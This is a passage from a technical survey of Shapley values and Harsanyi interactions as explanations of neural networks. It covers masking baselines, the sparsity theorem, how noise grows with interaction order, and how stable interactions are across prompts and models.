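| A row that matches the kept variable | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

In the second and third rows of the table, half of the runs that keep one variable use the input (1, 0) or (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. Drawing each variable separately produces such inputs even when no variable is kept. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods with professional analysts, reports that the analysts rated this variant the clearest, although it is the least realistic.

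### Filling the gaps to fit the rest

Conditional replacement, the last row of the table, avoids impossible inputs by drawing only values that fit the kept variables. The interaction is −0.5 because the value of each variable can be worked out from the other, so keeping either one gives as much information as keeping both.

Variables that the model ignores can get scores too, as in the earlier example with correlated variables. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of the ten variables. The other seven still had non-zero conditional Shapley values. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable could wrongly conclude that it does.

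In practice, few rows match the kept values. If blood pressure is measured precisely, for example, there may be no other row with the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the input is unique in the data, keeping any variable leaves only the input itself to average over. The output is then the same for every non-empty set of kept variables, so all variables get equal Shapley values whatever the model computes.

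The consequence for interactions is worse. Such a table of outputs follows the rule "at least one variable is present". Expressing that rule takes one OR interaction or, with ten variables, 1,023 AND interactions of equal size. A researcher could therefore find many high-order interactions in a purely linear model.

The usual remedy is to accept similar rows instead of exact matches. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) samples from the nearest neighbours, with distance measured only on the kept variables. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores changed with the tolerance. This brings back an arbitrary choice, now about how similar the rows must be.

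For images, a generative model can fill in the masked region. Picard and colleagues object to this with the known example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If we mask the snow, the generative model paints snow again to match the husky and the snowy scene, so the classifier's output hardly changes. If we mask the dog, it paints more snow, which may even strengthen the evidence for a husky. The snow then looks unimportant although the classifier relies on it.

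### Networks that learn to accept masks

A second network can also be trained to predict the original network's output from masked inputs. It receives zeros in the masked slots, plus a flag for each variable to distinguish masked values from real zeros. Training with squared error moves its predictions towards the original network's average output given the kept variables, because that average minimizes the expected error. The method therefore approximates conditional replacement, and the interactions it measures also reflect correlations in the data.

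The alternative is to train a separate regression for each set of kept variables. This has usually been more accurate, but eight variables require 254 regressions. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a new table as context and makes predictions without retraining. It also accepts missing values, so a researcher can mark the masked columns as missing.

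One test of TabPFN used eight variables with a known distribution, so the correct conditional Shapley values could be computed. TabPFN was more accurate than methods that generate the missing values when neighbouring variables had correlations of 0.5 or 0.9. Methods that assumed a bell-shaped distribution were more accurate still, but the data had that shape, and these methods became notably worse when the data had a different one. Across all the simulated and real datasets, TabPFN was usually the most accurate method. When it wasn't, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method and took a fraction of the running time.

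These results concern scores for single variables. Interactions are harder to estimate because the alternating sum can add up the errors in many outputs.

Fine-tuning the original network on masked inputs is another option, but it changes the network whose interactions the researcher wanted to measure. It also may not work well, since masking still shifted Llama's answers after Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned it this way. Even if the training worked perfectly, the network could infer a masked word from the others, so correlations between words would again affect the scores.

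### Compared with what?

Sundararajan and Najmi defend the fixed baseline as an explicit comparison. In their example, an applicant who has been refused a loan can use information about what they could change, such as getting a high school diploma, but not the fact that being younger would have helped. Setting the baseline's age to the applicant's own age leaves age out of every score, so the scores measure interactions among the other features at that age.

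Interactions measured against a specific baseline have a definite meaning. Suppose a model gives a score of 4 to applicants with both a diploma and a steady job, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has neither. Compared with someone who has both, lacking either one lowers the score by 4, and lacking both also lowers it by 4. The pair's interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 4 = 4, which cancels the double counting. Compared with someone who has a job but no diploma, all the effects are 0, because the model gives that person 0 too. Both results are correct, and an average over all applicants would blend them.

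Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that, for a given baseline, the Shapley value is the only score that satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself. One axiom requires a score of 0 for any variable the model ignores, and conditional replacement can violate it. The theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that choosing and interpreting one takes extra effort, and they suggest averaging over random baselines when no comparison stands out. Even a sensible baseline can produce unrealistic mixtures. For example, combining features of a 25-year-old applicant with those of a retired one can produce a retired 25-year-old.

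Later work often chooses the baseline according to how people use the model. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) place the baseline at the threshold where the user's decision changes. If a bank refuses loans when the predicted probability of default exceeds 0.5, the baseline is an applicant with a predicted probability of exactly 0.5. The log-odds for that applicant are 0, so all the effects add up to the log-odds of the actual prediction.

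Many inputs lie on such a threshold, and they can give different interactions when used as baselines. Suppose the log-odds are $x_1x_2 - 1$ and the input is (2, 2). The baselines (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are both exactly neutral, but the pair's interaction is 1 with the first and 0 with the second.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by setting every variable to the same percentile of its distribution, counted from the top if increasing the variable lowers the output. They then adjust the percentile until the output is neutral. They extend this to networks with hidden layers, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) instead projects the input onto the decision boundary. In the example, the closest neutral point is (1, 1).

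In tests on credit card data, the baseline of Izzo and colleagues was best at identifying variables whose removal hurt a retrained model, but on artificial data, averaging over baselines drawn from the data did better.

Zero remains a common baseline even when researchers state their choice explicitly. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark with known correct scores, defines those scores relative to a baseline and normally uses zero, because people usually consider it neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For a variable such as gender, it depends on which category the researcher coded as 0.

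For text, an explicit comparison could use real words instead of a special token. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase of the sentence among the possible references. To ask why "The service was terrible and the food was awful" counts as negative rather than positive, a researcher could replace "terrible" with "excellent" and "awful" with "delicious". Replacing one or both adjectives still leaves a normal sentence. Suppose the score for "negative" is 4 for the original, 0 with either adjective replaced and −4 with both replaced. The pair's interaction is then 4 − 0 − 0 − 4 = 0, whereas it was −2 when the words were masked.

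## Do sparse interactions show how the network reasons?

With any baseline, the Harsanyi interactions add up to the network's outputs on all $2^n$ masked samples. Quanshi Zhang's group and others who use its methods argue that if a few interactions are enough to reproduce all these outputs, those interactions are the patterns by which the network reaches its answer. Ren, Li and colleagues hold that these few interactions encode the same logic as the network, and Qin and colleagues treat the interactions as the parts of a language model's internal logic.

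The main objection is that an interaction may be "just a mathematical transformation" of the outputs, with no meaning in the network. It comes from within the group, in Li and Zhang's *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023).

### A test that cannot fail

Harsanyi interactions would match a network's outputs exactly even if those outputs were random numbers, yet Ren, Li and colleagues present the match as a test of faithfulness. For networks trained on census data, they measured the mean squared difference between the true outputs and the outputs rebuilt from several kinds of scores. The error was about $10^{-11}$ for Harsanyi interactions and above 50 for Shapley values. The first figure is rounding error, because the proof guarantees an exact match for any network.

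A short list of interactions is still informative. If the 1,024 outputs for ten variables were independent random numbers, more than half of the interactions would exceed 5% of the largest one, a common threshold for calling an interaction salient. A network with only 30 or 50 salient interactions therefore has a regularity that random outputs lack. Interactions are also informative if they recur in other inputs or other networks, or if they predict outputs that the researcher did not use to calculate them. Kang and colleagues used SPEX to fit functions that predicted outputs on new masks fairly well, but those functions were made of Fourier terms, not Harsanyi interactions.

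### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that interactions are sparse under certain conditions. Write $\bar u^{(m)}$ for the mean of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over all sets $S$ of $m$ variables. The conditions are:

1. No interaction involves more than $M$ variables, where $M$ is less than $n$.
2. The average output $\bar u^{(m)}$ never falls as $m$ rises.
3. Masking lowers the average only so fast. For some positive constant $p$ and all $m' \le m$,

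$$\bar u^{(m')} \ge \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p} \bar u^{(m)}.$$

If each variable adds a fixed positive amount, the average output is proportional to $m$ and $p = 1$ is enough. In the earlier three-variable example, the averages for one, two and three variables are 1/3, 4/3 and 6. Most of the output appears only when the last variable is added, so $p$ has to be at least 3.7.

The argument then runs as follows.

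1. Let $A^{(k)}$ be the sum of all interactions of order $k$. A given set of $k$ variables lies inside a share $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ of the sets with $m$ variables, so

$$\bar u^{(m)} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A^{(k)}.$$

2. Setting $m' = 1$ in the third condition gives $\bar u^{(m)} \le m^p\, \bar u^{(1)}$. The averages can therefore grow only as a power of $m$.

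3. From this, Ren, Gao and colleagues derive that $A^{(k)}$ grows roughly like $n^{p+\delta}\, \bar u^{(1)}$, where $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent.

4. A small sum could still hide many large interactions with opposite signs. Let $\eta^{(k)}$ be the sum of the order-$k$ interactions divided by the sum of their absolute values. Each salient interaction has an absolute size of at least $\tau$, so the number of them, $R^{(k)}$, satisfies

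$$R^{(k)} \le \frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\, |\eta^{(k)}|}.$$

The number of salient interactions then grows roughly as $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta^{(k)}|)$. A later paper, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), puts the total on the order of $n^{\xi}/\tau$, with $\xi$ between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice. For 20 variables, $n^{2.2}$ is about 730, while there are over a million possible sets.

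The sparsity result is weaker when interactions cancel. Ten variables have 45 pair interactions. Suppose 23 of them equal +1 and 22 equal −1. They sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 45, so $\eta$ is 1/45 and the bound allows all 45 to be salient. Cancellation between different orders also weakens the result, because it allows a larger $\delta$. With ten variables, if the orders cancel to within 1%, $\delta$ could rise to about 2, which would make the bound a hundred times looser.

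Strong cancellation occurs in language models. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompt and found 58 to 78 interactions per prediction that the other model did not share. The positive and negative effects of these interactions largely offset each other. They pooled interactions of all orders and counted both AND and OR interactions, so their figures don't give $\eta^{(k)}$ directly, but the cancellation makes it unsafe to assume that $\eta^{(k)}$ is large.

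The conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. With "green" and "hand" as the only variables, the average output is 0 when one word is present and 4 when both are, so no value of $p$ satisfies the third condition. Yet this network has only one interaction.

### Checks on language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the theorem on three language models from 2022 and 2023, using 1,000 sentences from the question-answering dataset SQuAD and ten words per sentence. They counted an interaction as salient above 5% of the largest one:

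| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that met the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of salient interactions | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Average bound from the theorem | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |
| Average number where the second condition failed | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

Estimates of $p$ ranged from roughly 0.9 to 1.5, so the average output rose almost in proportion to the number of words. With $M$ set to 9, the first condition excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

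That the counts stay below the bounds is no evidence for the theorem. Nobody can calculate $\eta^{(k)}$ without first measuring the interactions, and putting its definition into the bound gives

$$R^{(k)} \le \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|.$$

This holds for any table of numbers, because each salient interaction adds at least $\tau$ to the sum. The theorem's substantive claim is about how slowly the number of interactions grows with $n$, and a test that uses only ten-word sentences can't measure that growth.

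Counts of about 30 to 50 interactions out of 1,024 are informative because random outputs would give far more. The lists were also fairly short for the sentences that failed the theorem's second condition, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the sparsity. Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest that the models were not fully trained on such varied text and limit their claim to well-trained networks.

Qin and colleagues found similar evidence in newer models, where the largest 3% to 5% of AND and OR interactions nearly reproduce the outputs on every masked input. But that can still be many interactions. One of their questions, about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the answer options. Every set of words can have an AND effect and an OR effect, so there are 16,384 possible interactions, and 3% of them is about 490. That is far fewer than the 8,192 masked inputs, but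 too many to be a short list of reasons for the answer.

This result also benefits from the search for the shortest AND-OR list, which wasn't used for the plain Harsanyi counts from the older models.

### When a simple rule gives a long list

Ren, Gao and colleagues give several cases in which interactions are not sparse. One is parity, where the output is +1 if an odd number of variables is present and −1 if the number is even. Every non-empty set $S$ has an interaction of size $2^{|S|}$. With ten variables, all 1,023 interactions are non-zero, and 386 exceed 5% of the largest. Other cases are outputs that rise and fall periodically, such as the sine of a sum, and large OR relations, such as recognizing sky from any one of many blue patches. Random noise in the outputs also produces long lists of interactions.

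They set parity aside because it isn't typical of classification and, in their view, involves no inference patterns. But parity is a simple rule that a single Fourier term can express. Its list of interactions is long because AND effects are poorly suited to expressing that rule. By the same reasoning, a short list shows that AND effects describe the outputs compactly, which could be true of a network that works in some other way.

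One proposal for the OR relation is to treat the whole rule as one concept and remove it before looking for AND effects. This works if the researcher knows which rule to remove. The AND-OR search removes OR relations automatically, but not parity or other rules outside its vocabulary.

### The conditions depend on the baseline

Every condition of the theorem concerns outputs on masked samples, so whether a network meets a condition can depend on the baseline. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) is an example. If the baseline is 0, the output stays at 0 until we restore all three variables and then rises to 1, so it never falls. If the baseline is −1, the output goes from −1 to 1, back to −1 and up to 1 as we restore the variables one at a time, so the second condition fails.

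When Ren, Li and colleagues learned baselines to shorten the list of interactions, they kept each baseline value within a tenth of a standard deviation of the variable's mean. Even this small change usually reduced the number of strong interactions in a network trained on features of television news. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, which they say requires smooth inference on partly hidden inputs. Even if a network copes with objects partly hidden by other objects, it may respond differently to inputs masked with grey squares or end-of-text tokens.

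### Do the same interactions recur in other inputs?

Li and Zhang argue that if interactions were only a by-product of the arithmetic, the salient ones would probably change from one input to the next. So they collected the interactions that were most often salient among inputs of the same category. Lists of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in an average input. Signs were usually consistent too. On average, an interaction had its more common sign in over 80% of the inputs where it was salient (the minimum possible is 50%).

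Their data made such transfer easy to find. A column in a table means the same thing in every row, and for 3D shapes they used labelled parts, such as a motorbike's front wheel, as the input variables. For tic-tac-toe, they compared only boards with the same winning line, and any accurate classifier should respond to those three squares on all of them. Sentences can't be matched up in this way, because two sentences rarely contain the same words in the same roles.

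The cases where transfer broke down are better evidence. Li and Zhang trained networks to work out a location from wireless signal strengths, with some of the training labels randomized. As they randomized more labels, a list of the same length covered fewer salient interactions, and the signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. Universal matching still held exactly for all these networks, so transfer reflects something about what a network has learned that matching does not measure.

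Qin and colleagues tested language models by changing only the formatting of the prompt, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". When the model's answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept a similar size and sign. In the examples they plot where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% were still unstable, meaning they reversed sign or at least doubled or halved in size. Some simple interactions were stable. In the question about eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" moved only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

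Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal patterns are unreliable even when their answers are stable. The same data would also fit if the models reason in much the same way and the interactions are a fragile description of that reasoning. The extraction method casts further doubt on the conclusion, because Chen and colleagues got very different lists of interactions from the AND-OR search even for the same sentence and model. A small change in the outputs could also change the lists this much.

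### Do different networks share interactions?

Researchers have also compared networks trained for the same task, and their measures give very different impressions:

| Study | Networks compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | Same or different designs, same task | Share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in the other | 50% to 95% |
| Ren, Li and colleagues | Five-layer networks of the same design with different starting parameters | Overlap weighted by size, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
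| Lou and colleagues | Pairs of the more advanced language models | Share of the net score that comes from shared interactions | 61% to 77% |

The overlap Li and Zhang measured between the two networks' lists rises from 50% to 95% as they restrict the first network's list to stronger interactions. For randomly chosen sets, the overlap was usually below 5%. This comparison favors the real lists, because the random sets matched them in number but not in order (the number of variables in each interaction). If both networks' interactions mostly involve few variables, their lists will overlap more than random ones even without any common pattern.

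The lower figures of Ren, Li and colleagues partly reflect a stricter measure. If an interaction has size 3 in one network and 1 in the other, Li and Zhang could count both as salient, but the weighted overlap is only one-third. The overlap is low for ordinary networks, so two of them with the same design and training data can have interactions of quite different sizes. Training the networks on inputs with adversarial perturbations raised the overlap to between 0.45 and 0.63.

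Lou and colleagues found only 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction, compared with 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions still account for most of the score, partly because the measure adds up the unshared effects before taking the absolute value. If shared interactions add 3, while unshared ones add 10 and subtract 9, the shared part accounts for 75% of the score, even though the unshared effects have a total size of 19. These cancelling effects, which Lou and colleagues regard as noise, can change the output a great deal on a masked input, because only some of them are active there and they no longer cancel.

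For each prompt, Lou and colleagues selected a next token that both models ranked highly, which also favours agreement. They extracted interactions using the method of Chen and colleagues. If they used its joint version, which rewards agreement between networks, part of the overlap comes from the method. They acknowledge that they did not test larger or closed models and that they studied only single tokens, not multi-step reasoning.

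Even if sparse interactions matched a network's outputs on every masked sample, they would not show how the network computes those outputs. Harsanyi interactions are calculated from outputs alone, so two networks with the same outputs on all masked samples have identical interactions, even if their internal computations differ.

### Networks with planted rules

Ren, Li and colleagues tested their method on functions whose interactions are known, such as $x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$ with every input equal to 1. They gave the method the true number of interactions, took that many of the largest ones, and measured the overlap with the true list. A score of 1 means that the lists are identical. They also trained networks to reproduce known AND-OR functions:

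| | Harsanyi interactions | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| The same with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The first row mainly checks the arithmetic. With a baseline of 0, every product of variables that equal 0 or 1 is an AND, so the Harsanyi formula must recover it. The other rows are more interesting because the networks learned the rules from examples. But Ren, Li and colleagues assume that a network trained on a rule contains the same patterns as the rule. A network that gives the right outputs for inputs of 0 and 1 will have the right interactions however it calculates those outputs. The test therefore shows that the method recovers the function a network has learned, but doesn't test whether it recovers the mechanism.

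Li and Zhang ran a test in the opposite direction, recolouring photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red. A network can classify these images by colour without combining patches. Networks trained on them had weaker interactions between patches, relative to single-patch effects, than networks trained on the originals. This result makes sense, and it again concerns the function that the networks learned.

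### Same outputs, different mechanisms

A network can produce the "green hand" interaction without any unit that detects the pair. Let $g$ and $h$ be 1 if "green" and "hand" are present and 0 if they are masked, and compare two ways of calculating the score for "beginner":

$$4\max(0,\; g + h - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4g - 4\max(0,\; g - h).$$

The two networks both output 4 when "green" and "hand" are present and 0 otherwise, so each has a single interaction of 4. In the first network, the hidden unit is active when both words are present. In the second, it is active when "green" appears without "hand", and it cancels the 4 that "green" would otherwise add on its own. Switching off the hidden unit reveals this difference, because the first network then always outputs 0, while the second outputs 4 whenever "green" is present.

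The list can also contain patterns that the network does not compute. For example, a network could compute a majority vote of three variables by counting how many are present and comparing the count with a threshold. The vote's Harsanyi interactions are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. Someone who read these as inference patterns would wrongly conclude that the network has a detector for each pair and a fourth detector, for the triple, that counteracts them.

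*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the study of inputs and outputs behavioural and reserves "mechanistic" for the study of a model's internal computations. By that definition, masking is a behavioural method. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires a faithful explanation to match the model's internal mechanisms as well as its outputs.

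Zhang's group accepts part of this. Ren, Zhang and colleagues write that a good match between a network and a simpler model "cannot fully guarantee" that they use the same inference patterns. They also say that a network has no explicit neuron for each AND relation, and claim only that the network as a whole is equivalent to such a relation. They consider the explanation faithful because it combines matching with sparsity, transfer and consistent signs. These properties make the interactions a better summary of the network's behaviour, but the two "green hand" networks could share all of them. In HarsanyiNet, however, the interactions do describe internal units, because Chen and colleagues designed the units that way.

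Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits, meaning parts of the network, could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the internal activity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise shows that an interpretation doesn't determine which circuit it describes. So it would be unfair to reject interactions merely because other descriptions exist. The 2025 study mentions a more pragmatic standard, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. Interactions can predict the model's behaviour on masked inputs, but the "green hand" example shows that they don't predict what happens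 when someone changes the network's internals.

A harder test would use networks whose mechanism is known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers that implement a known circuit but have weights and activations similar to those of normally trained models. Researchers could measure the interactions in such a model, switch off one part of the circuit, and measure them again. If each interaction corresponds to its own piece of the computation, switching off that piece should remove the interaction and leave the others nearly unchanged.

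## What high-order interactions say about a network

Quanshi Zhang's group treats the order of an interaction as a sign of how well it carries over to new inputs. In their view, an effect among two or three image patches is probably a general pattern, while an effect among seven or eight is more likely to come from overfitting to peculiarities of the training data. Work on language models also finds that high-order interactions are the least stable when the prompt changes. But the Harsanyi formula magnifies small irregularities in the outputs more as the order increases, so some high-order interactions may reflect noise.

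### How noise grows with order

Suppose that each output $v(T)$ contains an independent error with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The interaction $I(S)$ adds or subtracts the outputs for all $2^{|S|}$ subsets of $S$. The variances of the errors add up whatever the signs:

$$\text{Var}[\text{error in } I(S)] = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (\pm 1)^2 s^2 = 2^{|S|} s^2.$$

For a pair, this is $4s^2$, a standard deviation of $2s$. For ten variables, it is $1{,}024s^2$, a standard deviation of $32s$.

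The number of sets also varies with order. If the outputs for ten variables were nothing but independent, normally distributed noise, the interactions would look like this:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 10 | 45 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 45 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of each | 1.4s | 2s | 4s | 5.7s | 8s | 16s | 32s |
| Expected total size, ignoring signs | 11s | 72s | 670s | 1,137s | 1,340s | 574s | 26s |

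The total is largest at the middle orders, a shape the group calls a spindle.

Researchers usually ignore interactions below a fixed threshold, but this filters out noise mainly at low orders. Suppose that masking the whole input changes the output by 6, the threshold is 3% of that (0.18), and $s$ is 0.01. The noise in a pair's interaction then has a standard deviation of 0.02 and almost never reaches the threshold. At order 8 the standard deviation is 0.16, so about a quarter of the sets exceed the threshold by chance. Across all orders, the plain Harsanyi formula would give about 35 false salient interactions, nearly all of order 6 or higher.

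A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a run doesn't reveal these errors. Rounding is one possible source. For example, Qin and colleagues ran their language models in a 16-bit number format, in which representable values between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart.

Another source is the network's irregular response to unnatural masked samples. The network produces these outputs itself, so they aren't measurement errors, but if they vary without a pattern, they affect the interactions in the same way as noise.

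### Two phases of training

In their 2024 paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues tracked interactions while training convolutional networks on four image datasets, two small BERT models on film reviews, and a network called DGCNN on 3D shapes. To make overfitting more visible, they randomly reset the labels of 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5% in a dataset of bird photographs. They measured AND and OR interactions among ten variables on 50 test inputs per network.

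Before training, the random weights produced a spindle-shaped distribution of interactions across orders. In the first phase of training, the middle- and high-order interactions shrank almost to zero, leaving mainly low-order ones. In the second phase, interactions of higher and higher order appeared. This phase began at about the time a gap opened between the network's loss on the training data and its loss on new data. Ren and colleagues therefore treat rising order as a sign of overfitting. They suggest tracking it for each training example to decide when to stop training or which examples to remove.

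Rounding errors can't easily explain the second phase, because the same procedure found few high-order interactions at the end of the first phase. The network's outputs on masked inputs must have become less regular. The added label errors probably don't fully explain it either, since the two phases also appeared on datasets for which the paper describes no such errors.

It is less certain that the new interactions are memorized patterns. Ren and colleagues say that a network learns useful and overfitted features at the same time, so the rise in order could partly reflect useful learning. They also report no error bars.

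The first phase may partly be an effect of the threshold, which is 3% of the average absolute change in output between the masked and complete inputs. If this change grows from 0.1 before training to 6 later, the threshold rises from 0.003 to 0.18, and a random interaction of 0.05 stops counting as salient even if it hasn't shrunk. Ren and colleagues also divide the strengths at each stage by a common factor, so their plots show the relative rather than absolute strength of each order.

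### A theory that starts from noise

To explain the second phase, Ren and colleagues treat training as a regression with gradually decreasing noise. Let $y_S$ be the fully trained network's output on a masked sample, and let $w_T$ be the interactions at an earlier stage. Their loss function is equivalent to

$$\underset{S}{\text{mean}}\Bigl(y_S - \sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T\Bigr)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_T 2^{|T|}\, w_T^2.$$

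The first term measures how far the current interactions are from reproducing the final outputs. The second is a penalty from the noise, and it is 256 times as large for an interaction of order 10 as for a pairwise interaction of the same magnitude.

High-order interactions also affect the first term less, because they are active in fewer masked samples. If the final network has a single interaction of order $k$ and the regression may use only that interaction, its best value is $1/(1 + 4^k\sigma^2)$ of its final size. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, this is 86% for a pair but only 9% for a set of five. As $\sigma^2$ falls, high-order interactions also approach their final size.

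The factor $2^{|T|}$ is the noise growth derived above, so the theory largely assumes that high orders are harder to learn. It also treats the noise in different interactions as independent. But under the paper's noise model, the error in $I(S)$ has a correlation of −0.71 with the error in the interaction that adds one variable to $S$, because the larger interaction includes every output used in $I(S)$, with the opposite sign.

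The theoretical distributions matched the measured ones well, but Ren and colleagues took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the best-fitting $\sigma^2$ at each stage, which made a close match easier to get. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly how $\sigma^2$ relates to the course of training.

### Decay and spindle shapes

Cheng and colleagues propose that the two phases involve different kinds of interactions. Those that generalize to new inputs become weaker as order increases, which they call a decay shape, while those that don't generalize form a spindle. They measure generalization by the overlap

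$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\sum_j \min(D_j^{\text{train}}, D_j^{\text{test}})}{\sum_j \max(D_j^{\text{train}}, D_j^{\text{test}})}.$$

Each $D_j$ is the average positive or negative part of one interaction over the training or test inputs. For example, if two interactions average 3 and 1 on training inputs but 1 and 1 on test inputs, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5.

The networks were LeNet, VGG-11, VGG-13 and AlexNet, all convolutional, trained on image datasets including MNIST, CIFAR-10, bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet. Averaged over ten categories, the overlap fell steadily as the order of interaction increased.

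A high overlap doesn't show that an interaction is meaningful. If every interaction were random noise with a new value for each input, each interaction's average positive part would be similar in the two groups. The overlap would be about 0.79 with 50 inputs in each group and would approach 1 with more inputs. The low overlap at high orders therefore suggests interactions that are strong in only a few inputs. Memorized patterns would produce this result, but so would noise that only occasionally exceeds a threshold.

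Some of the evidence for the spindle comes from experiments that disturb a trained network. Cheng and colleagues either added random noise to the weights of ResNet-20, VGG-11 and VGG-16 or added adversarial perturbations to the inputs, then measured how much each interaction changed. The changes formed a spindle, which was larger when the disturbance was stronger.

This is a weak test of the hypothesis. If a disturbance changes the outputs without any pattern, the changes in the interactions will form a spindle whatever the network has learned, as in the table of pure noise. The paper's formula for the spindle also starts from random effects, and gives a strength at order $m$ proportional to $\binom{\alpha n}{m}$, with $\alpha$ fitted to the data. With ten variables and $\alpha = 1$, the strength peaks at order 5, whereas independent errors in the outputs give a peak at order 6.

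A simple rule can produce the same shape. An OR among ten words gives an equally strong AND effect for every set of those words, so the total strength for sets of $m$ words is proportional to $\binom{10}{m}$. The AND-OR search should remove these effects, but not the ones produced by rules such as parity. Masking can also create high-order effects, as in the earlier example of a score that drops once half the patches are hidden.

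BERT-Medium is an exception to the training pattern, because it started with very low-order interactions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned these from its original training text. They caution that their theory describes overall distributions and doesn't show whether any particular interaction generalizes.

### How stable are interactions when a prompt changes?

In their test of prompt formatting, Qin and colleagues used five templates for the multiple-choice questions they gave to 50 open language models. They compared the interactions among the words of the question and answer options for each pair of templates. After scaling the interactions so that the largest had size 1, they kept those above 0.1 under at least one template and averaged

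$$\frac{|a - b|}{(|a| + |b|)/2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values of one interaction under the two templates. This is 0 if the interaction stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2 if it changes sign or disappears.

The averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. If an interaction keeps its sign, a score of 1.268 means it changed by a factor of about 4.5, and 1.752 means a factor of about 15.

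If $a$ and $b$ were unrelated draws from the same normal distribution, the average would be about 1.44, and keeping only the larger interactions would raise it. Scores near the top of the range are therefore about what unrelated numbers would give. But the scores contain some information, because models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers across templates. The ranking of the models was also nearly the same for 16 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20.

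Qin and colleagues call an interaction high-order if it includes more than about two-thirds of the words. These interactions were the least stable, and those with up to about a third of the words were the most stable. Noise grows with the number of words in an interaction, so we would expect this pattern even if a model handled simple and complex combinations equally reliably. If a new template shifts each masked output independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the interaction typically changes by 0.1 for a pair of words but by 1.6 for a set of ten.

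Four factors went with lower scores:

- **Fine-tuning:** almost all chat and instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base versions.
- **Size:** larger models in a series scored lower.
- **Architecture:** dense models scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks for each token. This held for models with similar numbers of active parameters.
- **Examples in the prompt:** the first worked example usually helped most.

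All four mainly made low-order interactions more stable and had little effect on high-order ones. Qin and colleagues find this surprising, because the low-order interactions were already the most stable. A simple explanation is noise. Suppose one factor halves the shifts in the example, and the interactions have size 0.5. The typical change in a pair falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a clear improvement. For a set of ten, it falls from 1.6 to 0.8, which is still larger than the interaction itself.

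Qin and colleagues also reached the same conclusions on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased or reordered instructions. The results for fine-tuning and model size seem the least likely to depend on the choice of mask token, because base and fine-tuned versions generally use the same token, as do all seven sizes of Qwen2.5.

### Pairs in small and large contexts

Deng and colleagues report a pattern that seems to conflict with these results. They find that networks encode the joint effects of pairs more strongly in small and large contexts than in middle-sized ones, a pattern they call the interaction bottleneck. For each context size $m$, they take each pair's mean joint effect $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ and average its absolute value over pairs and inputs. This average is typically a U-shaped function of $m$, with high values when the context includes less than 10% or more than 90% of the variables.

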